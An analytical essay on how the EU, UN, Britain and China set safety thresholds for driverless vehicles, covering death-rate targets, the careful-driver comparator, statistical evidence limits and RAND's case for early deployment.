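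ETSC objected to letting manufacturers define the criterion. It understood that approval authorities would review each one, but held that regulators should set acceptable safety levels and manufacturers should show that they meet them. The Commission left the task with manufacturers. An authority checks the manufacturer's argument through documents, audits, spot checks and tests. If the authority is satisfied, the regulation deems the residual risk acceptable for the vehicle's entry into service. The manufacturer remains responsible for safety over the system's lifetime.

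This arrangement has a practical advantage, because a manufacturer can fit the criterion to a bus route or port road that EU regulators know little about. But the manufacturer also gains from a loose criterion, and an authority has no binding number to help it resist one.

### What the accident data include and omit

According to the footnote, the figure is based on current accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars in the EU. Ciuffo and colleagues describe it as an extrapolation from those data but give no calculation. They note that aggregate records do not clearly separate competent, careful drivers from everyone else, or show which crashes the latest safety technology would have prevented. They add that records of fatal crashes are especially skewed, because the people involved do not represent the average careful driver. A figure drawn from such records reflects all current traffic,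 including drunk and reckless drivers, although under point 7.1.1 manufacturers are to consider careful driving where they have the data. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer could compensate for the inclusion of unsafe drivers by setting a more ambitious threshold.

The figure also covers the whole transport system, so it may not suit any particular vehicle. The guidance pairs each driverless service with a human-driven one: robotaxis with taxis, shuttles with buses, driverless lorries between hubs with ordinary lorries, and automated valet parking with manual parking. The manufacturer is responsible for finding data for the relevant service and location. If good data do not exist, the manufacturer may ask the authority to accept expert judgement or another approach.

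ETSC had warned about this step, giving the example of a manufacturer that based its criterion for valet parking on "decades old aggregated national data" for several kinds of vehicle, which could make roads less safe. EU road deaths have fallen by more than half since 2001, so a criterion based on 2001 deaths would be more than twice as permissive as one based on current deaths. ETSC wanted recent data from the same service and area, a criterion stricter than current performance, and regular reviews to tighten it. Point 7.1.1 still refers only to "existing accident data". Ciuffo and colleagues later described tightening the criterion over time as possible good practice, but no manufacturer has to do it.

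### The target per kilometre

Manufacturers may also measure deaths per kilometre or per trip, involvement in fatal crashes, injuries, collisions, or the energy of impacts. The choice matters, as a conversion shows. At an average speed of 40 km/h, the European figure becomes

10⁻⁷ deaths per hour ÷ 40 km per hour = 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per km,

or 2.5 deaths per billion kilometres. Just under 20,000 people a year die on the EU's roads. If motor vehicles there cover roughly 3.6 trillion kilometres a year, that makes about 5.5 deaths per billion kilometres. A driverless fleet that averaged 40 km/h and met the target would therefore cause fewer than half as many deaths per kilometre as present traffic.

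This estimate is rough, and it makes human drivers look slightly safer than the target's counting method would. It counts each death once, whereas the target counts deaths in any crash that involves the driverless vehicle, and many crashes involve two vehicles. The estimate also combines country roads, where many of the worst crashes happen, with the city streets where most robotaxis would operate.

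The comparison depends heavily on speed. A shuttle that averaged 18 km/h in a city centre could meet the hourly target while causing about 5.5 deaths per billion kilometres, the same as present traffic. A lorry averaging 80 km/h between hubs would have to stay below 1.25. An hourly limit allows slow vehicles more deaths per kilometre, although passengers travel to cover distance. The regulation lets the manufacturer choose, and a manufacturer of slow shuttles would prefer the hourly limit.

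### What a fleet's record can show

Suppose that 1,000 driverless vehicles each run 12 hours a day. In a year they log

1,000 × 12 × 365 = 4.38 million hours,

and the target allows them 4.38 million × 10⁻⁷, or about 0.44 expected deaths. By the rule of three, a manufacturer that relied on driving alone would need 30 million hours without a death to show compliance with 95% confidence. The fleet would take nearly seven years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours, or almost eleven years.

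A single year's record is weak evidence of whether a fleet meets the target. A fleet that exactly met it would have a 35% chance of at least one death in its first year, and a fleet twice as dangerous would have a 42% chance of none. A regulator who suspended every fleet after its first death would often suspend fleets that met the target.

Real fleets are smaller. MOIA's *Europe's first industrially produced roboshuttle with Mobileye technology enters pre-series production* (2026) announced that Volkswagen's commercial vehicle plant in Hanover would build up to around 500 driverless ID. Buzz vans over the year. Driving 12 hours a day, 500 vans would need almost 14 years to reach 30 million hours, and their software would surely change many times before then.

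Once vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must notify authorities without delay of crashes that cause substantial damage or injuries needing medical help, and must report every year on safety-relevant events. Ciuffo and colleagues accept such data as evidence of continued compliance if they are statistically significant, but data on deaths would take years to reach significance. ETSC wanted the criterion to cover serious injuries as well, which are far more common than deaths, so a manufacturer or regulator could detect a dangerous system sooner. It also wanted independent bodies to have direct access to the raw data, citing the diesel emissions scandal as a reason not to rely on manufacturers' reports.

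### Three routes to evidence before approval

A manufacturer needs evidence before the first sale, so Ciuffo and colleagues give three examples of how to get it without millions of hours of driving. Manufacturers may combine them.

The most thorough method is scenario-based simulation. Engineers vary the conditions in each known scenario, such as a pedestrian's speed or the distance to the car in front. They add statistical models of the system's weaknesses, such as the extra noise a sensor produces in poor conditions, and run the driving software through the resulting scenarios. They then weight each scenario by how often it occurs in the intended operating area. Simulation can cover far more situations than road testing, but its accuracy depends on the quality of the scenarios, the weights and the models of weakness. Crash databases also record severity in different ways and hold little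 information on the worst crashes.

Engineers can also replay complete recordings of real test drives through a particular version of the software. This gives an estimate of the collisions that version would have had, which the manufacturer can compare with the record of human drivers. It also reveals near misses, which the engineers turn into new simulated scenarios. The recordings capture a realistic mix of traffic, but the other road users in them were reacting to the car as it drove that day. If the new software brakes earlier or takes a different path, engineers have to model how those road users would have responded.

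The remaining route uses real driving but breaks the target into parts that are easier to test. Suppose that the cameras miss a pedestrian once in every 1,000 hours, that the laser sensor independently misses one in 10,000 of those pedestrians, and that every double miss is fatal. The fatality rate is then 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Testers can check the first number in about 3,000 hours and the second with about 30,000 encounters. Like the multiplication of failure rates in aviation, this calculation assumes that failures are independent, but fog could make both sensors fail at once. Ciuffo and colleagues accept the calculation only where the system's design supports a certain degree of independence.

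### Why simple addition can mislead

The guidance is not entirely consistent about how to combine these results. In its outline of the assessment, the manufacturer quantifies the residual risk in each scenario where a collision may be unavoidable, combines the figures into a "global residual risk", and compares this with the threshold. But Ciuffo and colleagues later warn that simply adding up residual risks "can lead to wrong conclusions and is not suitable", because the cases in question usually arise in rare conditions. They do not say what formula to use instead.

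The frequency of rare events is hard to estimate, and an error can determine whether a vehicle meets the target. Suppose a manufacturer estimates that a lorry will drop its load in front of the vehicle once in 10 million hours, and that one such event in five will kill someone. This adds 2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, a fifth of the target. If the true frequency is once in a million hours, the scenario adds 2 × 10⁻⁷ and exceeds the target on its own. The manufacturer would need millions of hours of recorded traffic to tell the two frequencies apart, and it may have hundreds of such scenarios to assess.

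Adding the scenarios together also counts a crash twice if it belongs to two of them, such as heavy rain and a hidden cyclist, which makes the vehicle look more dangerous than it is. The total leaves out scenarios that nobody has thought of, which makes the vehicle look safer than it is. A complete total would also have to include deaths from hardware failures and cyberattacks, which the three routes do not cover. Engineers have standard methods for estimating hardware failures, but Ciuffo and colleagues acknowledge that the EU has little experience evaluating the risk of attacks on these systems.

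The scenario-based simulation still depends on a weighted total, so the warning is best read as advice against treating a sum of weak estimates as a measurement, not as a rejection of all totals. Ciuffo and colleagues recommend supporting the numbers with qualitative arguments, which makes the decision depend somewhat less on calculation and more on judgement. They also point out that an authority can use the individual figures to find the most dangerous scenarios and make sure the manufacturer takes extra measures there, which is a good reason to require those figures as well as the total.

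### Valet parking and the limit on numbers

In March 2026 the Commission added a stricter scenario rule for automated valet parking. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits valet parking to 30 km/h and requires the system to "avoid all collisions" with people or obstacles in its path in the direction of travel. For valet parking, this replaces the graded limits for cut-ins and crossings. The approval authority, not the manufacturer, sets the pass/fail criteria for the tests. The amendment did not change Annex II, so point 7.1.1 and its footnote still apply to all uses, including valet parking.

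The Commission can demand more here because the cars are slow. Under the regulation's braking assumptions, a car needs about 8 metres to stop from 30 km/h and about 27 metres from 60 km/h. The manufacturer still has some influence over the test because it specifies the "smallest relevant object", which testers place at up to eight kinds of position, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. The regulation defines this object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. If a system cannot detect a crawling child, the definition alone does not require a test with one, although the 2022 text calls for special attention to children and prams and the authority may add conditions.

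The amendment was also a step towards lifting the limit on registrations of driverless vehicles. Since 2022, these vehicles have entered the EU market under a small-series scheme, which allows at most 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type per year. The European Commission (2025) told a member of the European Parliament that it planned to lift the limit for valet parking in 2025 and for the other uses by 2026. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (European Commission, 2026) lifted it for valet parking in June 2026, later than planned, but kept it for robotaxis, shuttles and driverless lorries.

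Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, can issue these small-series approvals once the manufacturer holds a certificate for its safety management system (*EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*). But in May, *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), from the German parliament's research service, reported that Germany had no significant rollout of vehicles that can drive without human supervision. In June, *Europe opening up to self-driving taxis* (Digital Journal, 2026) reported that robotaxi trials would start across Europe in the coming months, seven years late. By September, *From Madrid to Zagreb, Europe's autonomous vehicles are multiplying* (Euronews, 2026) described "a wave of approvals across the EU", from Tesla's FSD driving software to driverless lorries that connect Lidl's warehouses. It is unclear how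 many of these were granted under the 2022 regulation, because countries can also admit automated vehicles under national law, as Germany has done since 2017.

The German research service reports that the Commission justified the limit partly by the small number of vehicles available. The limit also reduces the harm from a mistaken approval. If a vehicle type turned out to be ten times as dangerous as the target allows, 1,500 vehicles running 12 hours a day would cause between six and seven deaths a year, and 100,000 would cause about 440. But the limit also slows the collection of evidence. A manufacturer that put 1,500 vehicles on the road at the start of every year would need about two and a half years to log 30 million hours, even if nobody died.

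## The United Nations rule that driverless cars match a careful human driver

The United Nations rules require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver, and leave each manufacturer to explain what that means for its vehicle. They suggest no death rate, unlike the European Union's earlier rules, which suggest one but let manufacturers use other measures. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where several dozen governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted the UN rules on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists Canada, China, the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States as supporters, so the "competent and careful" standard is likely to influence certification in most of the large car markets.

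### Two treaties with different legal effects

The forum adopted two parallel instruments because its members belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement that the EU, Japan and South Korea use. Such a regulation binds a country once the country applies it, and participating countries recognise one another's approvals, according to the law firm blog Inside Global Tech (2026). Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for national law under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, China and Canada. Each party should start the process of adopting some or all of the text, and should give the forum its reasons in writing if it cannot, according to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. The law firm Sidley Austin thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations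 (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

Regulation 185 is not yet in force and can take effect no earlier than about 30 January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted only if six months pass without objections from more than a fifth of them. Even when it takes effect, it will not bind a country that has objected or has given notice that it will not apply the regulation from that date.

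### Company procedures and rules of conduct

Both instruments require the manufacturer to run a safety management system, a set of company procedures covering the vehicle's development, production and use on the road. Internal and external audits check these procedures. The manufacturer tests the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It must show that the simulations are credible, which includes knowing where their results stop being reliable. It then assembles a safety case to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. After launch, it monitors the vehicles, investigates safety-relevant events and reports them to the authorities.

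These duties depend on each other. Suppose a manufacturer claims in its safety case that a shuttle can cope with pedestrians at night. The evidence might be 100,000 simulated crossings, along with track runs showing that the simulated cameras perform about as well as the real ones. If shuttles in service then repeatedly brake late for people in dark coats, reports of this undermine the claim, and the manufacturer has to revise its assessment of the hazard. The authority can also ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests before it accepts the case.

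At a meeting in March, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely on these elements more than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Sidley likewise found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the draft global text.

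The text contains rules of conduct for the automated driving system (ADS). One states that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The system must also detect and respond to anything relevant to driving, and aim to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. These rules are fixed thresholds in form, but no manufacturer can promise that a large fleet will never cause a collision, so in practice an authority has to judge whether the remaining risk is reasonable.

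The first rule also depends on how "cause" is interpreted. If an automated car brakes hard for a plastic bag and is hit from behind, an investigator could blame the braking, or the driver behind for following too closely. To decide, the investigator needs some idea of how a good driver would have reacted to the bag, so even this rule relies on a comparison with a human driver.

### Two ways to define the careful driver

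*Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper from Britain's Department for Transport, quotes the rule's central requirement, which sets the careful driver as the minimum only "as a general concept". The paper treats this as a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. But the concept doesn't specify a reaction time or crash rate, so somebody has to set these before engineers can test a vehicle against it.

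Britain raised the problem while regulators were drafting guidance on the new rules. Its 31 May proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the concept. The proposal names two kinds of approach.

Under the first, engineers compare the system with a reference driver. They might build a simple model of a person who takes a certain time to react and then brakes with a certain force, then run the model and the automated system through the same simulated emergencies. The comparison is repeatable and produces a number. However, because each simulation begins when the emergency does, it cannot show whether a better driver would have avoided the emergency.

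The other approach is to describe what a careful driver does, such as leaving room, signalling early and slowing down near a school, and check whether the system does the same. Assessors can then identify bad driving before it hurts anyone. But they may disagree about how much room is enough, and driving well in a test does not prove that a fleet will have few crashes.

The July 2026 text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* does not presume that either approach is better and allows manufacturers to combine them. It describes the careful driver as a technology-neutral comparator and says that manufacturers should account for national differences. It also says that anyone using data on human drivers should select, process and interpret it carefully. The guidance could be adopted in March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and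 Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Even then it may settle little, because a further proposal would state that its examples are not compulsory and that authorities should assess each safety case on its own merits.

### Three verdicts on one cut-in

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice. An automated car is travelling at 108 km/h on a motorway. A van in the next lane, travelling at 72 km/h, indicates for two seconds and then moves across, 15 metres ahead of the car. The car is closing on the van at 10 metres per second. To avoid a collision it needs a gap of at least

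v × t + v² / (2a),

where v is the closing speed, t the time before it brakes and a its braking, here 6 metres per second squared.

Suppose the reference driver takes one second to brake after the van crosses the line. That driver needs 18.3 metres to stop and hits the van at a closing speed of 23 km/h. System A takes 0.8 seconds to brake, needs 16.3 metres to stop and hits the van at 14 km/h. System A passes because it did better than the reference driver.

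An assessor who looks at behaviour would also consider the two seconds before the van moved. A careful driver would have seen the indicator and slowed down, but System A kept its speed until the van crossed the line, so it fails. System B has the same reaction time but also responds to the indicator, braking gently at 2 metres per second squared for the last 1.2 seconds before the van moves. When the van crosses the line, the gap is 16.4 metres and the closing speed has fallen to 7.6 metres per second. System B then needs only 10.9 metres, so it avoids the van and passes under both readings.

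A regulator could also compare fleets with the average human driver. Suppose human drivers meet 100,000 cut-ins over 10 million kilometres and crash in one out of 20,000, which makes five collisions. A fleet using System A has three collisions over the same distance and passes. System B leaves such long gaps that other drivers cut in three times as often as they do with human drivers. Each cut-in is half as likely to end in a collision, but the fleet has 7.5 collisions and fails.

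| Test | System A (ignores the indicator) | System B (slows early, leaves long gaps) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference driver who brakes after 1 second | Pass | Pass |
| Behaviour of a careful driver | Fail | Pass |
| Average human crash rate | Pass | Fail |
| Reference driver who brakes after 0.5 seconds | Fail | Pass |

The last row changes only how soon the driver in the model brakes. A driver who brakes after half a second needs 13.3 metres and would have avoided the van, so System A no longer matches the reference driver. The crash-rate result depends just as much on which drivers System A is compared with. If sober, attentive drivers have only two such collisions over the same distance, System A fails that test as well.

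The EU's published formula for cut-ins leaves manufacturers less choice. At this closing speed, it requires an ordinary car to avoid the collision if it has more than 1.08 seconds. The van left 1.5 seconds, so System A fails regardless of which model its manufacturer prefers.

Koopman and Widen would reject System A even though it crashes less often than people do, because they treat avoiding negligent driving and reducing total harm as separate conditions. That seems right for a car that ignores a visible signal. But careful driving is not sufficient either, because a regulator who checked only for that would approve System B, a fleet that has 50% more collisions than the drivers it replaces.

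### Britain's Act and its draft principles

British law includes both a comparison with human drivers and an aggregate outcome test. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a Statement of Safety Principles that aims to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes British roads safer than they would otherwise be.

Road deaths could rise even if every robotaxi matched a careful human driver, because cheap robotaxis might attract passengers from trains or lead people to travel much further. An examiner who assesses one vehicle cannot detect this.

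The wording of the first aim follows a long debate. The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland had consulted on three standards: matching a competent and careful driver, matching a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and being safer overall than the average driver. Everyone agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed on the details, and the Scottish Law Commission records the view that all three standards were too low. When a previous government later proposed the competent and careful driver standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

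The current UK government published a draft statement in June 2026, took comments until 9 September and plans to put the final version before Parliament in 2027, according to *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The draft keeps the careful and competent driver as the minimum standard and defines good driving through ten principles about behaviour, which include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and behaving predictably. The minister must have "particular regard" to these principles when deciding whether a vehicle can travel safely by itself, which leaves more discretion than a checklist would.

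Some people had suggested a numerical standard instead, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department for Transport gives several reasons for leaving it out. British trials will be too small to produce statistically significant results for some years. Risk varies between types of road, official statistics miss some collisions, and some police forces have had problems recording them. A crash rate also becomes known only after the vehicles are on the road, so it cannot inform the decision to allow them there. These are good reasons not to make a crash rate a condition of entry, but they do not rule out publishing one as a target for later years.

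The department also rejected a standard higher than that of a careful driver. It argues that nobody has defined one, that it would go beyond the international rules, and that it would delay vehicles likely to improve safety. The first point is weak because "careful driver" has no agreed definition either, as the department acknowledges in describing the responses to its earlier call for evidence.

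The draft rests on the belief that if each vehicle behaves like a careful driver, the fleet as a whole will be as safe as careful drivers and so improve road safety. This is plausible, but System B shows how it could be wrong. As a check, the Act requires the minister to monitor the fleet and report every year on whether it is meeting both aims. Britain would thus judge conduct before authorisation and outcomes afterwards, although the early reports will be limited by the same shortage of data that ruled out a numerical standard.

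Under Principle 6 of the draft, vehicles should improve safety for everyone and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". A taxi service that cut total deaths but tripled the risk to pedestrians would presumably breach it. The word "disproportionate" still allows some increase, although the department explains that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group. Under Principle 10, data used for comparisons with human drivers should come from similar places and sufficiently represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, so a manufacturer could not easily rely on a national average.

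### China's mandatory standard

China's rule is more prescriptive. On 4 August 2026 its industry ministry announced a mandatory national standard that takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The standard covers cars, buses and lorries with Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which don't need a person to take over within their operational design domain. It excludes automated parking, for which the EU has its strictest collision rule.

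Under the Chinese standard, manufacturers must maintain safety procedures throughout a vehicle's life and carry out simulation, field and road tests. Level 3 vehicles must also monitor whether the driver is ready to take over. Much of this resembles the UN text. China's representative told the drafting group in January that the national rule builds on the global draft "with additional and more detailed provisions". The duties China Daily describes do not include a maximum crash rate. The main difference from Britain's draft is that the Chinese standard is legally binding on manufacturers, whereas Britain's principles guide a minister's judgement.

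### Whether manufacturers choose their own standard

A safety case has advantages over a fixed list of tests. One set of rules can cover vehicles that face different dangers, such as a city shuttle and a motorway lorry. Engineers can use new methods without waiting for governments to amend a regulation, and a manufacturer cannot pass just by tuning its software to a few published scenarios. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supported the draft's focus on performance over prescriptive requirements. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir praised the technology-neutral approach and argued that common rules would prevent confusion and extra work for developers.

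But this freedom benefits the manufacturer. In the cut-in example, the maker of System A would choose a reference driver who takes a second to brake, and could defend that choice as realistic. The authority would have no binding standard for rejecting it, just as it has none under the EU regulation. The manufacturer also knows far more than the authority about where its system performs badly.

Mutual recognition adds to the difficulty under Regulation 185, because a weak assessment in one country could affect roads in many others. For automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining the careful driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Another country might accept a less demanding definition, and a manufacturer could apply there first. Switzerland asked in January whether the regulation's expertise requirements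 for approval authorities also apply to countries that receive a vehicle approved elsewhere. Britain's representative replied that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. The 1998 agreement gives governments more protection against weak assessments elsewhere, because it lets them set stricter rules than the global text.

The regulation itself has some gaps. In September, Britain listed requirements with no provisions for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Japan has raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from the camera image to the decision. Investigators may struggle to reconstruct why a car with such a system crashed, which makes the system's safety case harder to check. A second phase of work will consider amendments, with proposals due by January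 2029.

Regulators can use reports from vehicles in service to correct a mistaken approval, but deaths are too rare to reveal the mistake quickly. The European Commission has therefore studied warning signs in records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and the time to collision scored 0.832. These results are promising, but the records come from human drivers. An automated car that can safely follow more closely than a human might still trigger the warnings. There might also be no warning before a crash if the car fails to recognise a pedestrian.

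Regulators could keep the rule flexible and still limit the manufacturer's influence over the standard by publishing two things. The first is a reference driver, with a set reaction time and braking force for common emergencies. The second is a short list of behaviour that no safety case may excuse, such as ignoring a visible indicator. Manufacturers could still choose how to build the vehicle and gather the evidence. Levy and Perl argue that an authority should fix the acceptable failure rate before testing begins, and the same reasoning applies to the human driver with whom a manufacturer compares its car.

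## RAND's case for early deployment and the objections to net harm as the test

Britain's Act requires careful driving from each vehicle and safer roads overall, but humans keep driving while a regulator waits for proof of both. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American research organisation RAND, estimates how such waiting affects road deaths. It compares a policy that lets driverless cars go on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that hold them back until they are 75% or 90% safer. Waiting did not reduce long-term deaths in any of the futures the researchers explored. At best the totals were comparable, and at worst waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

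### How the model counts deaths

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain that their model does not predict the future. The user supplies the assumptions:

- how much travel would grow without driverless cars, and how much safer ordinary cars would become
- when driverless cars arrive, how far they spread, and whether they lead people to travel more
- how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade the cars already sold

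The model then calculates each year's deaths with and without driverless cars. If the amount of travel stays the same, the calculation for a single year reduces to

lives saved = D × a × s,

where D is the number of deaths with human drivers only, a is the share of miles that driverless cars drive, and s is how much safer they are per mile. If 40,000 people would have died, and driverless cars drive a fifth of all miles at half the human death rate, they save 4,000 lives that year.

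RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures the researchers modeled. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020. They are about 90% safer by 2035, drive 80% of American miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulations keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. They then spread faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

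A simplified calculation shows where the difference comes from. If 40,000 people a year would die with only human drivers, and adoption and safety rise in straight lines between RAND's figures, early release saves 840,000 lives over 50 years and waiting saves 432,000. RAND's totals are higher because they include growth in travel, but the ratio is almost the same.

Early release saves only 57,000 of the 840,000 lives in the first 15 years, while the cars are still improving. It saves the rest later, when the cars are as safe as the strict policy would have required and many more people already use them. Early release saves more lives mainly because adoption takes decades and starts 20 years sooner.

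### Which assumptions drive the result

Changing one assumption at a time in the simplified version gives these totals:

| Policy and assumption | Lives saved in 50 years |
|---|---|
| Early release, 90% safer after 15 years | 840,000 |
| Early release, 90% safer only after 30 years | 768,000 |
| Early release, at first 20% more dangerous than human drivers | 831,000 |
| Early release, never more than 10% safer | 96,000 |
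| Early release, halted after 5 years and restarted in year 25 | 303,000 |
| Waiting 20 years for cars that are 90% safer | 432,000 |
| Waiting 15 years, because the cars improve without mass sales | 576,000 |

How fast the cars improve matters little, as long as they do improve. If cars released early never improved, releasing them would save far fewer lives than waiting for better ones. RAND argues that waiting could match early release only if the cars improved rapidly without widespread deployment, which it considers implausible because driving software improves largely through experience on the road.

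That argument looks weaker now than in 2017. *Ten Times Safer* (Changing Lanes, 2026) reports that the robotaxi company Waymo has had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers in the same cities, over 220 million driverless miles. Americans drive more than ten thousand times that distance in a year, so large safety gains evidently do not require mass sales. But Waymo did need to carry passengers on public roads, so its record does not show that a developer could achieve such gains by testing alone. Even if the cars reach the 90% bar after 15 years instead of 20, waiting still leads to 264,000 more deaths in the simplified version, because adoption starts late.

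More travel could also reduce the benefit. A car that is 10% safer per mile causes more deaths than before if its owner drives more than 11% farther. RAND's model lets users include this effect, but a test of safety per mile would leave it out.

In the row for cars that start out 20% more dangerous than human drivers, the cars cause about 200 extra deaths in their first three years, when few people own one, but still save almost twice as many lives as waiting 20 years. This result is uncomfortable for supporters of early release. Kalra and Groves do not propose releasing such cars, but over a 50-year horizon their reasoning would allow it if the cars' improvement depended on sales. Koopman and Widen object that this exposes today's road users to more danger for the sake of future ones. They also ask how heavily to discount a benefit that may never arrive.

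A disaster could reverse the result. Kalra told RAND that a backlash against a crash "could grind the industry to a halt", and that the right policy probably lies between the two extremes. In the table, early release saves considerably fewer lives than waiting if a 20-year halt begins after five years. But if waiting carried no risk of a halt, early release would still save more lives on average unless the chance of that halt exceeded about 76%, or about 49% if the halt lasted for the rest of the 50 years.

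The record so far suggests a smaller effect, since crashes have stopped individual companies but not the industry. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports that the share of Americans afraid to ride in a driverless car rose from 63% to 73% between October 2017 and April 2018, a period that included a widely reported death in Arizona involving an Uber test car. In October 2023, a crash in San Francisco led to the suspension of operations at the robotaxi company Cruise, but Waymo continued to operate.

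The model also leaves out hacking, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*. When RAND published the report, Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, an autonomous vehicle company. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

Even the RAND report does not recommend releasing autonomous vehicles as soon as they are safer than the average driver. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes the report's conclusion that requiring them to be only slightly safer may be too permissive given what society expects of machines, and that "a middle ground" may save the most lives.

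### Whether anyone can measure net harm in time

To apply the 10% rule, a regulator would have to know that a car was 10% safer. Koopman and Wagner (2020) point out in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* that RAND's analysis treats the car's safety at release as perfectly known. Kalra conceded the difficulty in 2017: "No one yet knows how we will demonstrate that level of safety."

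Koopman and Widen put the American death rate at about one per 74 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a company would need 222 million miles without a death to show that its cars are no worse than that average. Showing a 10% improvement would take about 18 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 244 deaths and the safer cars about 219, which is just enough of a difference to rule out chance at 95% confidence. When Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies had driven perhaps one to three million miles each. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, likewise concluded that test driving alone cannot provide this evidence before release.

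A car that is 90% safer than human drivers would probably complete those 222 million miles without a death, so a large safety advantage can be detected in far fewer miles than a small one. This is a problem for RAND's policy because its permissive threshold needs the most evidence, and most of that evidence could come only from cars already on sale.

An advocate of the aggregate test can reply that a regulator must base its decision on expected harm, even if that harm is unproven. Refusing approval is also a decision, and the harm it might cause is uncertain too. Crashes and injuries provide evidence sooner than deaths do. Koopman and Widen accept this but doubt that minor crashes predict deaths accurately.

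Koopman and Wagner offer a way to act before the evidence is conclusive. The developer tests as much as is practicable, follows sound engineering methods, and maintains a culture in which staff report problems. After release, it watches for near misses and corrects their causes without waiting for deaths. They argue for continued monitoring because rare events add up. Suppose a thousand different hazards each arise once in 10 billion miles. Together they arise once in 10 million miles, but 100 million miles of recorded driving would contain only about ten of them, and the cars would meet the rest for the first time in service.

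A fair human baseline is also hard to choose. Koopman and Widen imagine comparing a new car with advanced safety equipment, driven in fair weather on empty city streets, with the average American driver. The average American car is 12 years old, and the human average includes snow, twilight, dangerous rural roads and some drunk driving. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile varies by a factor of about five with the type of road alone. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash on the safest roads and five on the most dangerous over equal distances, for an average of three. A driverless car that uses only the safest roads and has two fatal crashes over the same distance is twice as dangerous as the human drivers around it, but a third safer than the human average.

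The obvious remedy, which Koopman and Widen recommend, is to compare like with like. Comparing robotaxis with sober people in new cars measures how well the software drives, but a supporter of the aggregate test might prefer a comparison with the trips robotaxis actually replace, which measures the effect on deaths. If robotaxis often carry people home from bars, some of those trips would have had a drunk driver in an old car, and replacing them saves lives.

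A similar disagreement arises when the safety gain comes from other equipment, a situation Koopman and Widen call a "risk subsidy". Suppose that over some distance people in ordinary cars have 100 crashes, people in new cars with automatic emergency braking have 80, and the same new cars driven by a computer have 90. The maker can advertise a 10% improvement over ordinary cars, although turning the computer on adds ten crashes. Koopman and Widen cite a 2023 analysis by Goodall, which estimated that early adopters of one automation feature had an 11% higher crash rate with it on than off.

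An aggregate test can catch this if the regulator compares the car with the best available alternative, which is a person driving the new car, not the old fleet. The maker might answer that customers would not have bought the new car without the automation, so the ten avoided crashes are real. A regulator could avoid the argument by requiring emergency braking in all new cars.

The hardest measurement problem is that one fault can affect every car at once. Human drivers make mistakes separately, but a faulty software update, a power cut that disables traffic lights or an overloaded mobile network can affect hundreds of driverless cars together. Koopman and Widen argue that this may invalidate forecasts that assume cars fail independently.

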